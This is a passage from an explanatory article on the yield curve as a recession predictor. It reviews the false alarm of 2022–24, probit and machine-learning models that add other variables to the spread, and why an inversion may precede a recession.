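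Chinn, who writes for Econbrowser, disagreed. The inversion before the 2007–09 recession had begun about a year and a half before the economy peaked, and only about that much time had passed since the two-year version inverted in 2022. Chinn also adjusted the spread for an estimate of the term premium, which made little difference to how inversions had lined up with past recessions. He agreed with Harvey that it was too early to drop the recession call.

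That was a fair reply in March 2024, because the three-month version had inverted 16 months earlier and the longest lead in BMO's count was 17 months. A month later, the historical record no longer supported it.

The strategists were right about that episode, but their opinion is not strong evidence of a lasting change. The similar consensus before 2007 was wrong, and this time the strategists had just watched the economy grow through 16 months of inversion. The poll also did not ask them to predict which future inversions would not be followed by a recession.

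### What the miss does to the model

Adding the failed prediction to the data changes how the model fits earlier recessions. Chinn fitted a probit model with the spread and the short-term rate, first to data from 1960 to 2018 and then to the full sample, assuming that no recession had begun by August 2026. Researchers often include the short rate because the curve can flatten when short rates rise or when long rates fall, and these changes may affect the economy differently.

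Chinn counted a probability above 33 percent as a recession prediction. With the estimates from before 2019, the model predicted every recession after 1960 except the pandemic recession, which he set aside as atypical. With the full-sample estimates, it no longer predicted the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, and the pseudo-R² fell from 0.30 to 0.25. Both sets of estimates produced a false alarm for 2024.

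The second set of results is more damaging. A model usually looks good on the data used to fit it, but this one got all three recessions and 2024 wrong even though that data included their outcomes.

A flatter curve relating the spread to the probability can produce this pattern. The New York Fed's formula, with a slope of −0.633, gives 41 percent at a spread of −0.5 and 71 percent at −1.7. If new data changed the slope to −0.42 and the constant to −0.75, the same spreads would give 29 and 49 percent, and only the deeper inversion would remain above the 33 percent line. These numbers are only an illustration, but the inversions before the last three ordinary recessions were much shallower than the one that began in 2022. The 1990 recession barely crossed the line even under the New York Fed's formula, which gives 34 percent for a spread of −0.21.

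Defenders can fairly object to the fixed threshold. In a model with the spread alone, re-estimation changes the probabilities but not their order, as long as a lower spread still means a higher risk. A forecaster could therefore lower the threshold and reproduce the old model's pre-2019 calls exactly, including its false alarms. Chinn's model also contains the short rate, so the order can change a little, but the objection mostly holds. The curve still inverted before those three recessions, but the new estimates change how much risk a reader should attach to a shallow inversion.

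The added years also include the two-month pandemic recession, which may account for part of the fall in the pseudo-R². Chinn did not separate its effect from that of the long inversion.

The New York Fed's published probabilities do not reflect the miss because the bank estimated its model's constants using no data after 2009. The best current estimate of recession risk would include the later years.

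Evidence on growth from recent data is mixed. In *Term Spread Volatility as a Leading Indicator of Economic Activity*, Megaritis, Bakas and colleagues (2026) used monthly data from January 1990 to June 2025. After controlling for share prices, inflation, housing starts and several other variables, they found that a spread one percentage point wider was associated with 0.85 points more growth in industrial production over the next year, a statistically significant result. The estimate for employment was 0.38 points and not significant. In longer-term out-of-sample forecasts, the spread did worse than its own day-to-day volatility within the month. The spread therefore still has some value for predicting output, but its volatility may be a better predictor.

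### One miss or a longer decline

The simplest defence is that this was one episode, and that the model gave only a probability of recession. The many high readings between 2023 and 2024 are not separate failures, because they all came from one long inversion during which the economy kept growing.

Eight of the ten inversions since 1966 have now correctly predicted a recession. BMO used stricter rules, leaving out the 2019 inversion and counting the recessions of 1957 and 1960, which came without an inversion, as misses. That gives seven out of 11, or 64 percent, since 1957. (BMO also gave a success rate of 71 percent since 1980, but its own rules seem to give five out of six, or 83 percent.) Such a record would still be respectable for most economic indicators.

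The sceptics' best argument is that no inversion since the one in 2006 has clearly foreshadowed an ordinary recession. The curve has inverted twice since the 2007–09 recession. A pandemic followed the first inversion, and continued growth followed the second. Two cases are too few to show that the signal has stopped working, but the latest clear evidence that it works is almost twenty years old.

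Chinn and Ferrara think the spread still helps to predict recessions when a model also includes the debt service ratio.

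## The case that combined models predict better

When Estrella and Mishkin added other variables to the spread in 1998, the out-of-sample forecasts usually got worse. Economists kept trying, partly because the yield curve has sometimes flattened for reasons that seemed largely unrelated to a coming recession. Most added one or two variables chosen for economic reasons, while others fed more than a hundred series into a machine-learning model. The added variables greatly improve forecasts a few months ahead. The gains are smaller a year ahead, where the spread predicts best, and they depend on very few recessions.

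### The level of interest rates

A model with the spread alone treats a rise in short-term rates and an equal fall in long-term rates as equivalent. Wright (2006), in *The Yield Curve and Predicting Recessions*, saw no reason why they should be. A rise in short rates usually means that the Federal Reserve is tightening policy. A fall in long rates may only mean that the term premium has shrunk, which makes borrowing cheaper and should help growth. Wright therefore added the federal funds rate to the probit model:

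P(recession at some point in the next h quarters) = Φ(a + b × spread + c × federal funds rate)

With quarterly data from 1964 to 2005 and a horizon of four quarters, the coefficient on the spread, b, was −0.76 and the coefficient on the funds rate, c, was 0.35. Wright subtracted the long rate from the short rate, so the published b is positive. A funds rate 2.2 percentage points higher therefore raises the risk of recession as much as a spread one point lower. If the model gives a 20 percent chance of recession, raising the funds rate four points without changing the spread increases that chance to 71 percent.

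Adding the funds rate raised the pseudo-R² from 0.29 to 0.50. In Wright's other tests, the inflation-adjusted funds rate added nothing, and a measure of the expected extra return on long-term bonds, used as a proxy for the term premium, was significant only at the six-quarter horizon.

The out-of-sample gains were smaller. Wright re-estimated the models each quarter from 1980 and found that adding the funds rate cut the root mean squared error from 0.36 to 0.33 at two quarters and from 0.37 to 0.34 at four. At six quarters it made no difference. Because the models use only interest rates, this comes close to a real-time test, although a forecaster in 1980 had no particular reason to choose this equation.

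The two models' forecasts differed most when the yield curve was flat and interest rates were moderate. In 1995 and 1998, the model using only the spread estimated a nearly 50% chance of a recession within a year. The model that also used the funds rate estimated a lower chance, and no recession came. That model also gave more warning before the 1990 recession.

The two models' estimates differed again in early 2006, when the spread alone implied a risk above 50 percent and the larger model about 20 percent. These figures are higher than the New York Fed's because they cover a whole year rather than a single month. At a spread of zero, Wright's spread-only probability is 61 percent, according to Econbrowser's *The yield curve and predicting recessions* (2006), while the New York Fed's formula gives 30 percent. According to the same post, Wright's work seems to have influenced Ben Bernanke,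 then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who had said the flat curve did not signal a significant slowdown.

Wright's lower figure was a good forecast for the four quarters it covered, since no recession began in 2006. But the curve inverted later that year and a severe recession began in January 2008, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the forecast that the flat curve was harmless.

A high funds rate might also predict recessions only because both were common in the 1970s and early 1980s. Wright checked this by letting the model's constant change in 1984. The change was not statistically significant and hardly affected the other coefficients. However, Wright suspected that stability tests on so few recessions would miss even large shifts.

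Adding the short-term interest rate to the spread did not help in 2023, when short rates were high and the curve was deeply inverted. Econbrowser's *The Debt-Service Ratio and Estimated Recession Probability* (2023) reports that a model with both variables gave a 68 percent probability of recession in March 2024.

### Corporate credit spreads

Companies pay more to borrow than the government does, and the difference, called a credit spread, widens when lenders worry about defaults. King, Levin and Perli (2007), in *Financial Market Perceptions of Recession Risk*, tested whether credit spreads improve recession predictions based on Treasury yields. Using 54 financial series for 1988–2007, they fitted logit models to each series and to all 1,431 possible pairs to predict whether the economy would be in recession exactly twelve months later. They then ranked the models by a criterion that rewards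 a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

The best pair combined the credit spread on five-year high-grade (AA-rated) bonds with the ten-year minus two-year Treasury spread. The table shows selected models' average out-of-sample recession probabilities for the 2001 recession and for the expansion after it. A good model has a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second.

| Predictors | April–November 2001 | December 2001–April 2007 |
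|---|---|---|
| Constant only | 5% | 10% |
| Federal funds rate | 2% | 1% |
| Ten-year minus three-month spread | 58% | 9% |
| Ten-year AA credit spread | 89% | 17% |
| Both of these spreads | 95% | 7% |
| Five-year AA credit spread and ten-year minus two-year spread | 94% | 2% |

The yield spread and credit spreads gave false alarms at different times. The flat yield curve of 1997–98 produced recession probabilities above 20 percent for several months, while credit spreads stayed low except for a brief jump when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed. Credit spreads then gave false alarms in 2002 and 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. A model that gives a high probability only when both spreads signal a recession avoids most of these mistakes.

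With 1,431 pairs and only 16 months of recession, some pairs were bound to fit well by luck. King and colleagues also ranked the pairs using data that included the 2001 recession, so the out-of-sample figures for the top pairs somewhat overstate their accuracy. Their weighted combination of all the models partly addresses this problem because they recalculated the weights before each test. Its median forecast probability of recession was 89 percent for the recession months and 4 percent for the expansion months.

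An unweighted average of the pairs did much worse, at 27 and 13 percent, because most of the 54 series had no predictive value. The worst measured changes in the growth of silver prices. Adding series can therefore make a forecast worse unless the method gives the useless ones almost no weight.

King and colleagues presented the mid-2000s as a success for their approach. The yield curve was flat or inverted in 2006, and models that used it alone gave what they called an "alarmingly high probability of recession". Credit spreads were near record lows, so their preferred combination of the two spreads implied very little risk, much like professional forecasts at the time. King and colleagues counted the Treasury spread's signal as a failure because no recession had begun by April 2007.

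Their draft is dated August 2007, and the recession began five months later. The low reading was still strictly correct, because yields from 2006 produce forecasts for months in 2007, and the economy was not in recession in any of them. But the rule of exactly twelve months penalizes the spread for warning too early. The spread also warned too early by this rule before the 1990 recession, when the curve was most inverted in March 1989. By the usual count of inversions, the spread's 2006 warning was a success, and the low credit spreads would have led a forecaster to dismiss it.

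The preferred model's estimate for April 2007 looks worse. It put the risk of recession at essentially zero, and if it used that month's yields, it was a forecast for April 2008, the fourth month of the recession. When King and colleagues accounted for the uncertainty from the short sample, they found a mean probability of 12 percent and a 90 percent range from 0 to 83 percent. That range described what they knew more fairly than the near-zero estimate did.

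Later evidence on credit spreads is mixed. Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, summarize a 2016 study by De Pace and Weber, which found that spreads on riskier, high-yield bonds lost predictive power after 2000, while the Treasury spread became predictive again at long horizons.

Broader indexes of financial conditions, like the one Coe and Vahey tested on its own, combine credit spreads with other measures. In January 2023, Chinn added such an index to the Treasury spread, which made the forecast for January 2024 less accurate. In Econbrowser's *Term Spread Recession Forecasts for January 2024*, the larger model put the probability of recession in that month at 87 percent, but no recession occurred. Chinn noted that the larger model also gave a false alarm for 2009–10.

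### Share prices, margin debt and the earlier spread

The spread may already be widening when a recession is close, so a forecaster who looks only at today's value could underestimate the risk. Liu and Moench (2014), in *What Predicts U.S. Recessions?*, therefore added the spread from six months earlier. This older spread had a negative coefficient at short horizons, so an inversion six months ago raises the estimated risk even if the spread has since widened.

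They then added more than 30 other indicators to these two spreads, one at a time. For the out-of-sample test, they estimated the models on data from January 1959 to August 1985 and forecast the period from then through December 2011, which included three recessions. They used the first published figures for economic data and dropped any series that lacked them. The table gives the AUC.

| Months ahead | Spread | With spread six months earlier | With best third indicator |
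|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.96 (one-year return on the S&P 500) |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 (one-year return on the S&P 500) |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 (five-year Treasury yield minus funds rate) |
| 18 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 (margin debt) |
| 24 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 (one-year Treasury yield minus funds rate) |

For forecasts three months ahead, adding the older spread and share prices improves the model from little better than guessing to ranking recession months almost perfectly. Investors sell shares when they expect profits to fall, and three months before a recession they may already see the first signs.

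The gains were much smaller at twelve months. The best third indicator, itself an interest-rate spread, raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.90. At 18 and 24 months, adding the older spread made the forecasts worse, and the best model at 24 months scored no higher than the spread alone.

Margin debt, the money investors borrow from brokers to buy securities, was the one less familiar variable that did well. It measures how much the financial system relies on borrowing, which can force investors to sell when prices fall. It significantly improved the in-sample forecasts at 18 and 24 months, but out of sample it raised the 18-month AUC only from 0.91 to 0.93, which was not a significant improvement on the spread alone.

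Even these small gains are probably overstated. Liu and Moench chose the best third indicators by their scores in the test period itself, and with more than two dozen candidates, one will usually beat the spread by chance. Their significance test also assumes that neighbouring months are independent, although the test period had only three recessions. The improvements at three and six months are large enough to remain after allowing for both problems, but the improvement at twelve months may not be.

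### The debt service ratio

The spread is a good measure of tight monetary policy, but recessions can also begin when a borrowing boom ends. Borio, Drehmann and Xia (2019), in *Predicting recessions*, argued that such recessions have become more common. In the advanced economies they studied, inflation and short rates rose sharply before recessions between 1970 and 1984, and the yield curve inverted deeply. Since 1985, inflation has been fairly steady before recessions and the spread has narrowed much less, but credit and property prices have usually boomed. They suggested that freer financial markets and central banks' focus on inflation had allowed these booms to grow larger.

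One of their measures was the debt service ratio of households and non-financial companies. When the ratio is high, borrowers have less left to spend and are more exposed to a fall in income. The ratio rises some time after borrowing does, as repayments come due, which may be why it gives advance warning.

In US data for 1985–2017, the ratio had an AUC of 0.96 one year ahead, against 0.93 for the spread, but the difference was not significant. Borio and colleagues found both variables significant in a combined model but described the gain over the spread alone as very limited. Two years ahead, the ratio added nothing to a model that included the spread.

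They also tested the ratio on US recessions after 1995, using models fitted to earlier data. Its AUC was 0.98 one year ahead and 0.82 two years ahead. They called the test quasi-real-time because they had to use revised figures. The spread did as well in this test as it had over the full sample. They did not test the ratio and the spread together out of sample for the United States because there were too few data.

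Those results rest on three recessions and 14 quarters, and Borio and colleagues advised taking them "with a large pinch of salt". Before 1995 the sample contained only one recession, and the ratio predicted it perfectly. A single cut-off in the ratio separated all the quarters that came a year before recession from all the others. A probit model then has no best coefficient, because a larger one always fits better, and the estimated probability jumps from zero to one at the cut-off.

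In a panel of 16 advanced economies, the ratio predicted recessions significantly better than the spread at one and two years. Out of sample, its AUC was above 0.6 at both horizons, while the spread was no better than guessing. Borio and colleagues attributed much of the spread's failure to default risk. When investors fear that a government may not repay its debt, long-term yields rise and the curve steepens, as it did in some euro-area countries before the debt crisis of 2011–12. With Ireland, Italy and Spain excluded, the spread's in-sample AUC rose to 0.71 one year ahead, still below the ratio's.

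This explanation also limits how far the panel's results apply to the United States, because investors attach almost no default risk to Treasury securities. The foreign results are good evidence that heavy debt payments precede recessions, but weaker evidence that an American forecaster who already uses the spread should add the ratio.

Borio and colleagues also tested how well the models predict the start of a recession. For half of the recession quarters, the economy had already been in recession a year earlier, so the usual test gives a model much of its credit for predicting that a recession will continue. Forecasters usually want to know when an expansion will end. When the researchers excluded periods already in recession, the ratio and the other measures of the financial cycle still tended to beat the spread in the panel.

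### A variable chosen after the miss

Chinn and Ferrara's 2026 paper, *Missing Recessions*, makes the most direct claim that a combined model explains the false alarm of 2024. They considered whether the link between the spread and recessions had changed, the term premium had behaved differently, the model had left out something important, or the recession had failed to arrive by chance.

In the US results reported on Econbrowser, the spread model had a pseudo-R² of 0.33 with data up to 2019 and 0.26 over the full sample. Adding either an estimate of the term premium or the expected change in unemployment hardly changed the fit. Expected unemployment was marginally significant, though, and there was a good reason to include it, since investors who expect unemployment to rise also expect rate cuts. The model with expected unemployment and the funds rate kept the 2024 recession probability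 below 40 percent, Chinn's threshold for calling a recession, but it missed the 2008–09 recession.

Adding the debt service ratio raised the pseudo-R² to 0.57. The resulting model predicted the recessions of 1990–91 and 2008–09 and gave no false alarm for 2024. Chinn and Ferrara then fitted the model only to pre-2020 data. It predicted the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09 but not the pandemic recession, and it still predicted no recession in 2024.

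The pre-2020 version is the best evidence for the ratio, because the model's coefficients could not have been adjusted to fit the recession that did not come. But the economists chose the variable after seeing that the spread had failed. In *Why has the inverted yield curve failed?*, a blog post about Chinn's work, New Deal democrat (2024) worried about "just so" indicators that fit the past without an economic justification or a testable prediction.

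The ratio is less open to this charge than most explanations offered after the event. Borio and colleagues had a reason to expect it to matter, and they published their results three years before the curve inverted in 2022. Chinn and Ferrara were also testing it before anyone knew how 2024 would turn out. Econbrowser's *Recession Probabilities (using data through end-2022)* lists the ratio, with financial conditions and foreign yield spreads, among the variables in a joint project under way in 2023. In *The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial Variables*, Chinn and Ferrara (2024) reported that the ratio and foreign spreads often improved the in-sample fit substantially.

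However, forecasters were trying several combinations and did not agree. The table shows some forecasts they published before the outcome was known.

| Variables added to the spread | Forecast for | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Financial conditions | January 2024 | 87% |
| Short rate | March 2024 | 68% |
| Short rate, debt service ratio and apparently foreign spreads | March 2024 | 41% |
| Financial conditions, debt service ratio and foreign spreads | within twelve months | 85% |

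The last of these came from the economist David Rosenberg, who called it the "full model". Business Insider reported that it drew on a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper and that Rosenberg considered it better than the yield curve alone. Although the model included the debt service ratio, it produced one of the highest recession probabilities among the period's false alarms.

The third forecast, which Chinn published in September 2023, was better, with a squared error for March 2024 of 0.17, against 0.46 for the model with only the spread and the short rate. But its recession probability of 41 percent was just above the threshold that Chinn later used, so anyone applying that threshold in 2023 would have predicted a recession.

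The same post shows how sensitive the estimate was to the debt service ratio. The model's probability rose from 12 percent for February 2024 to 41 percent for March, after what Econbrowser called a "pretty modest" rise in the ratio. A steep coefficient can produce a jump like this. In Borio and colleagues' US model with both variables, a rise of half a standard deviation in the ratio would raise a probability of 12 percent to 39 percent. A small revision to the ratio could therefore determine whether the model warns of a recession.

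The debt service ratio is also published late, whereas the yield spread has neither problem. When Chinn updated the forecasts that month, the published data ended in March, so Econbrowser's *recession forecasts with and without debt service ratio* (2023) extrapolated them to June.

The number of variables that Chinn and Ferrara tried also matters. They and others tested financial conditions, foreign spreads, the debt service ratio, an estimated term premium and expected unemployment, and Chinn also tested a measure of credit spreads. If each of these six additions had an independent one-in-five chance of removing the 2024 alarm by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be 74 percent.

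The ratio had more support than the other variables. In Econbrowser's *Recession Probabilities based on Multiple Financial Measures*, it was the only one of three financial measures that remained significant when Chinn included all three. In July 2024, a model with the ratio had a pseudo-R² of 0.56. Adding foreign spreads raised this only to 0.58, according to Econbrowser's *recession probabilities for june 2025* (2024).

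The debt service ratio gave a reason in 2023 to doubt the spread's warning, but it is not fair to say that the combined model predicted continued growth. The next test will come when the curve inverts again. The case for the model will be much stronger if the ratio is low and no recession follows, or if the ratio is high and a recession follows, especially if forecasters set the coefficients and the threshold beforehand.

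The ratio would not have helped before the pandemic. Borio said in a Quartz interview about the research, *The top economist at the “central bankers’ central bank”*, that the financial measures looked less worrying than the spread, which was then flat and sometimes negative.

### Eight countries since 2022

The years since 2022 offer a limited test of the ratio outside the sample that made it popular. In *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?* (2026), Chen fitted probit models on data from 1995 to 2021 for the United States and seven other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Chen then forecast recessions twelve months ahead for 2022 to early 2026 and compared the models by Brier score.

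Adding the debt service ratio improved the forecasts in Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States but made them worse in France, Germany and Japan. Models without the ratio gave a high chance of recession in 2024 for the United States and Sweden, and adding the ratio visibly reduced it. In Germany, the ratio substantially raised the estimated risk.

An improvement in five of eight countries is weak support. If the ratio were useless and had an even chance of improving the forecasts in each country, it would improve them in at least five about 36 percent of the time. The eight countries also shared the same inflation and rise in interest rates, so they amount to fewer than eight independent tests.

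Another weakness of the American result is that no US recession occurred in the test period. The best possible forecast was therefore a probability of zero throughout, and any variable that lowered the probability would have improved the score. The test shows that the ratio helped to avoid a false alarm, but not whether the model would have detected a real recession.

Chen's German result also conflicts with that of Chinn and Ferrara, who found that the ratio explained the missing recession in Germany as well as in the United States. Different estimation periods or recession dates might explain the difference. Chen used dates from the Economic Cycle Research Institute for countries outside the United States, and noted that a high probability could reflect economic weakness that never became an official recession. Until someone reconciles the two results, the ratio's success in Germany depends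 on how the researcher sets up the model.

Chen compared the scores with 0.25, the Brier score of a forecaster who always forecasts a 50 percent chance. This is a very easy standard to beat for an event as rare as a recession. A constant forecast of 15 percent would score 0.02 in a period with no recession.

### Models with more than a hundred inputs

A forecaster who doesn't know which variable to add could include them all and use a statistical method to choose among them. But a model with 100 inputs can fit a few recessions in many ways, most of them useless for predicting the next one. Billakanti and Shin tried to reduce this problem by simplifying the inputs.

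They used 122 monthly US series covering output, employment, housing, prices, interest rates and financial markets. They coded each series as 1 if its current value was unusually weak by its own history and 0 otherwise, which they called the at-risk transformation. The idea is that knowing employment has fallen helps a lot in judging recession risk, while knowing whether its growth is good or very good helps little.

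They set the cut-off for weakness from the typical values of the series during recessions before 1990. They then put the ones and zeros, along with their values three, six and twelve months earlier, into a logit model with a penalty on large coefficients. The first forecast was for January 1990. They then added one month of data at a time, re-estimating the model after each addition, until the end of 2024. They apparently used revised data, so a forecaster at the time would have had somewhat different figures.

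The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of recession months that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged months that are in recession. The curve shows how precision changes as the forecaster lowers the threshold to catch more recessions. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores the base rate, which was 0.086 (36 recession months out of 420). This score penalizes false alarms more than the AUC does, and false alarms matter more when expansions are much longer than recessions.

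The table below includes boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision rules. The last two rows are calculated from the recession dates.

| Twelve months ahead, 1990–2024 | Precision-recall area | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 122 series, at-risk | 0.398 | 0.087 |
| 122 series, boosted trees | 0.351 | 0.098 |
| 122 series condensed into eight common factors | 0.314 | 0.108 |
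| 122 series, ordinary penalized regression | 0.170 | 0.121 |
| Ten core indicators, at-risk | 0.451 | 0.117 |
| Eight interest-rate spreads, at-risk | 0.451 | 0.103 |
| Eight interest-rate spreads, boosted trees | 0.416 | 0.086 |
| Ten-year yield minus funds rate only, at-risk | 0.384 | 0.121 |
| Ten-year yield minus funds rate only, boosted trees | 0.255 | 0.109 |
| Eight indicators of the real economy, at-risk | 0.107 | 0.233 |
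| Constant 8.6%, the frequency in 1990–2024 | 0.086 | 0.078 |
| Constant 16.4%, the frequency in 1960–89 | 0.086 | 0.085 |

The at-risk method was much better than ordinary penalized regression on the same 122 series. When Billakanti and Shin resampled the data, ordinary regression had the higher precision-recall area only 2.6 percent of the time. Boosted trees scored higher than the at-risk method in about a third of the resamples, so the evidence that it beats them is weaker. The 95 percent range for the at-risk method's score was from 0.107 (barely better than guessing) to 0.647 (very good).

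The improvement over a single spread is small. A yes-or-no indicator of whether the spread was unusually low scored 0.384, almost as high as the model using all 122 series. The larger model had a much better Brier score, so its probabilities were closer to the outcomes even though it ranked the months only slightly better. Boosted trees that used the actual size of the spread also had a better Brier score than the yes-or-no indicator, which fits Estrella and Mishkin's finding about the depth of inversions.

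Billakanti and Shin also compared their Brier scores with 0.25, a lenient benchmark that Chen used too. A year ahead, the at-risk model scored 0.087. Forecasting 16.4 percent every month, the frequency of recessions between 1960 and 1989, would have scored 0.085 over the next 35 years. The model could rank months by risk a year ahead, but its probabilities were no more accurate than this constant. It did far better three months ahead, with a Brier score of 0.049 and a precision-recall area of 0.718.

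Small design changes made a large difference. When Billakanti and Shin chose a separate cut-off for each group of series, the twelve-month area rose from 0.398 to 0.508. It fell to 0.313 with a separate cut-off for every series, and to 0.274 without the earlier values of the series. A researcher in 1990 could not have known which version would do best.

Most of the information about the coming year seems to be in interest rates. Eight spreads, including the extra yield on corporate bonds, scored higher than the full set of 122 series. Eight indicators of output, employment, income, housing and sales scored 0.107, hardly better than guessing. When the full model forecast three months ahead, seven of its ten most important inputs were spreads, although share prices and M2, a broad measure of the money supply, also ranked highly.

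The conventional AUC leads to a similar conclusion. The at-risk model scored 0.826 at twelve months, while the plain ten-year minus three-month spread scored 0.846 in Choi and colleagues' test on 1996–2020. This comparison gives no sign that more than a hundred additional series improve the ranking a year ahead, though it doesn't prove that the single spread is better, because the periods differ.

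Some newer models add a measure of market volatility to the spread. Billakanti and Shin's survey of earlier research includes a 2024 paper by Hansen that combined the spread with the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to move. Hansen's paper followed the two variables through their joint cycle and reported better recession forecasts than from the spread alone in data for 1950–2022. The VIX begins only in 1990, so values before then are reconstructions.

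## What the spread measures and whether that has changed

Forecasters can use the spread without knowing why it works, as long as it keeps predicting recessions. After a false alarm, they need to know why it works to judge which inversions they can safely ignore. Economists disagree about the inversion that began in 2022 partly because they disagree about what an inversion measures.

### Why an inversion might precede a recession

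The simplest explanation for why the spread predicts recessions is that tight monetary policy both flattens the curve and slows the economy. High short-term rates cause the slowdown by making borrowing more expensive, so households and companies gradually spend less. If so, an inversion should matter less when policy is loose. Cooper, Fuhrer and Olivei (2020), in *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve*, found that an inversion probably overstates the risk of recession when the policy rate is low relative to the neutral rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Policy was unusually loose by that standard when the curve inverted in 2019.

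Another explanation is that the expectation of a recession causes the inversion. Investors who expect a recession also expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates, so they buy long-term bonds and long-term yields fall. Engstrom and Sharpe (2018) called this "reverse causality" in *(Don't Fear) The Yield Curve*. The inversion itself would then do no harm, except perhaps by frightening people. But professional forecasters also try to predict recessions, and their year-ahead forecasts have been poor. Either bond investors know more than the forecasters do, or the spread reflects something besides expectations of a recession.

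The third explanation concerns banks, which borrow for short periods and lend for longer ones. Phillips describes the gap between long and short rates as effectively a lender's profit margin. When the gap closes, banks have less reason to lend, and companies that depend on bank credit cut back.

These explanations have different implications when something unusual inverts the curve.

| Explanation | If bond purchases invert the curve | If temporary inflation inverts the curve |
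|---|---|---|
| Tight policy | Less worrying, because lower long-term rates make borrowing cheaper | Less worrying while short-term rates are low after subtracting inflation |
| Expected slump | Less worrying, because investors may not expect a slump | Less worrying if investors expect rate cuts only because inflation will fall |
| Bank lending | Still worrying, because long-term lending pays less | Still worrying if banks respond to today's margin |

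All three could be true at once. Bauer and Mertens (2018) thought that causation probably ran in both directions (*Information in the Yield Curve about Future Recessions*).

The American curve may also measure conditions abroad. Ahmed and Chinn (2023), in *Do Foreign Yield Curves Predict U.S. Recessions and GDP Growth?*, averaged the spreads of Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom for 1979–2021. This foreign spread predicted US recessions within the next year better than the American spread did, but the American spread was better at longer horizons. Ahmed and Chinn suggested that American tightening slows other economies, which then buy fewer American exports.

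### What banks earn from a steep curve

Minoiu, Schneider and Wei (2023), in *Why Does the Yield Curve Predict GDP Growth?*, provide detailed evidence for the bank explanation. Good economic news can steepen the curve and increase lending at the same time. To address this problem, they used, among other methods, changes in foreign governments' holdings of Treasury securities, which move the term premium for reasons that have little to do with the American outlook. In those tests, a half-percentage-point increase in the premium raised banks' loan growth by 1.1 percentage points, compared with average growth of 3.8 percent.

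They also studied what happened after May 2013, when Ben Bernanke said the Federal Reserve might slow its bond purchases, and the term premium jumped. Over the next year, banks with less capital made loans 11 percent larger than better-capitalized banks did, and charged slightly less for them. They compared loans to the same company, so stronger demand for credit can't easily explain the difference.

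However, this evidence concerns only the term premium, while the popular version of the argument concerns the whole spread. In the earlier example, bills yield 5 percent and the ten-year yield is 4 percent, made up of the 3.5 percent that investors expect short rates to average and a term premium of 0.5 points. A bank that funds a ten-year loan at these rates with short-term borrowing loses one percentage point a year at first, but it expects its funding costs to fall. Over the ten years it expects to earn an average of half a point a year, which equals the term premium. An inversion caused by expected rate cuts therefore need not make lending unprofitable, although a bank that is short of capital may not be able to wait for its funding costs to fall.

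Other research gives less support to the bank channel. Engstrom and Sharpe (2022) report in *(Don't Fear) The Yield Curve, Reprise* that William English, Skander Van den Heuvel and Egon Zakrajšek found that a steeper curve tended to lower bank share prices. The steeper curve improved banks' interest margins, but this effect faded after about two years. The bank channel seems to be real, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to turn an expansion into a recession.

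### Whether to subtract the term premium

If the spread predicts recessions because it reflects expected interest rates, the term premium only obscures the signal. Johansson and Meldrum (2018) made this argument in *Predicting Recession Probabilities Using the Slope of the Yield Curve*, using a premium estimate from a model by Don Kim and Jonathan Wright. By that estimate, the ten-year premium fell from a peak of around 4 percentage points in the early 1980s to close to zero in early 2018.

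Because the premium has changed this much, inversions of similar depth can imply very different expected falls in short rates. In early 1981 the spread averaged −2.18 points. With a premium of 4 points, investors must have expected short rates over the next ten years to average about six points below their level at the time. In the spring of 2023 the spread was about −1.70 points. If the premium was still near zero, investors expected an average only 1.7 points lower.

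Johansson and Meldrum fitted one probit model to the ordinary spread and another to the spread minus the premium, using data for 1973–2007. In early 2018 the ordinary spread was about 1.2 percentage points, and the model based on it gave a 30 percent chance of a recession within a year. The adjusted model gave a lower chance than the 19 percent average in a survey of economists at the time. No recession came, so the adjusted forecast was better, but the two models had given similar probabilities for most of the earlier period.

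Tests over longer periods have reached the opposite conclusion. Bauer and Mertens subtracted a different estimate of the premium and found that the adjusted spread predicted recessions less accurately than the unadjusted spread in data for 1972–2018. They got the same result when they repeated Johansson and Meldrum's calculations. In their view, a negative spread meant a high risk of recession whether the spread was negative because of a low premium or low expected rates.

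Miller (2021), in *Unpredictable Recessions*, reached a similar result while studying whether investors know about recessions several years ahead. Today's yields imply a ten-year yield and a three-month yield for any future date, and the difference between the two is a forward spread. For each forward date, Miller fitted a probit model that predicted whether a recession would occur in the following twelve months. The models used yields from November 1971 to January 2019, ending there to leave out the pandemic. The table gives the AUCs published in the Federal Reserve's *Unpredictable Recessions, Accessible Data*.

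| Start of the twelve months | Forward spread | Forward spread without the premium |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 2 quarters ahead | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 4 quarters ahead | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 8 quarters ahead | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 12 quarters ahead | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Removing the premium lowers the AUC in every row. Miller suggested that this may be because forward ten-year yields depend on securities that mature in more than ten years, for which estimates of the premium are less accurate, or because the premium itself contains information about recession risk. The first reason can't be the whole explanation, because removing the premium also lowers the AUC of today's spread, which doesn't use those securities.

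Measurement error may be a simpler problem. Subtracting a poor estimate of the premium from an accurately measured spread adds error, which could make the forecasts worse even if the true premium contained no information. These tests are a good reason not to use the adjusted spread for forecasting, but they don't prove that a fall in the premium is as bad a sign as a fall in expected rates.

Direct tests of the premium have also produced conflicting results. Minoiu and colleagues found that it helped predict GDP growth, while Andrew Ang, Monika Piazzesi and Min Wei found in 2006 that it did not. This may be because the premium combines payments for different risks. Luca Benzoni, Olena Chyruk and David Kelley found in 2018 that the part for inflation risk and the part for uncertainty about real interest rates had opposite effects on the estimated chance of recession, so they could partly cancel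 out in the total.

### Bond purchases

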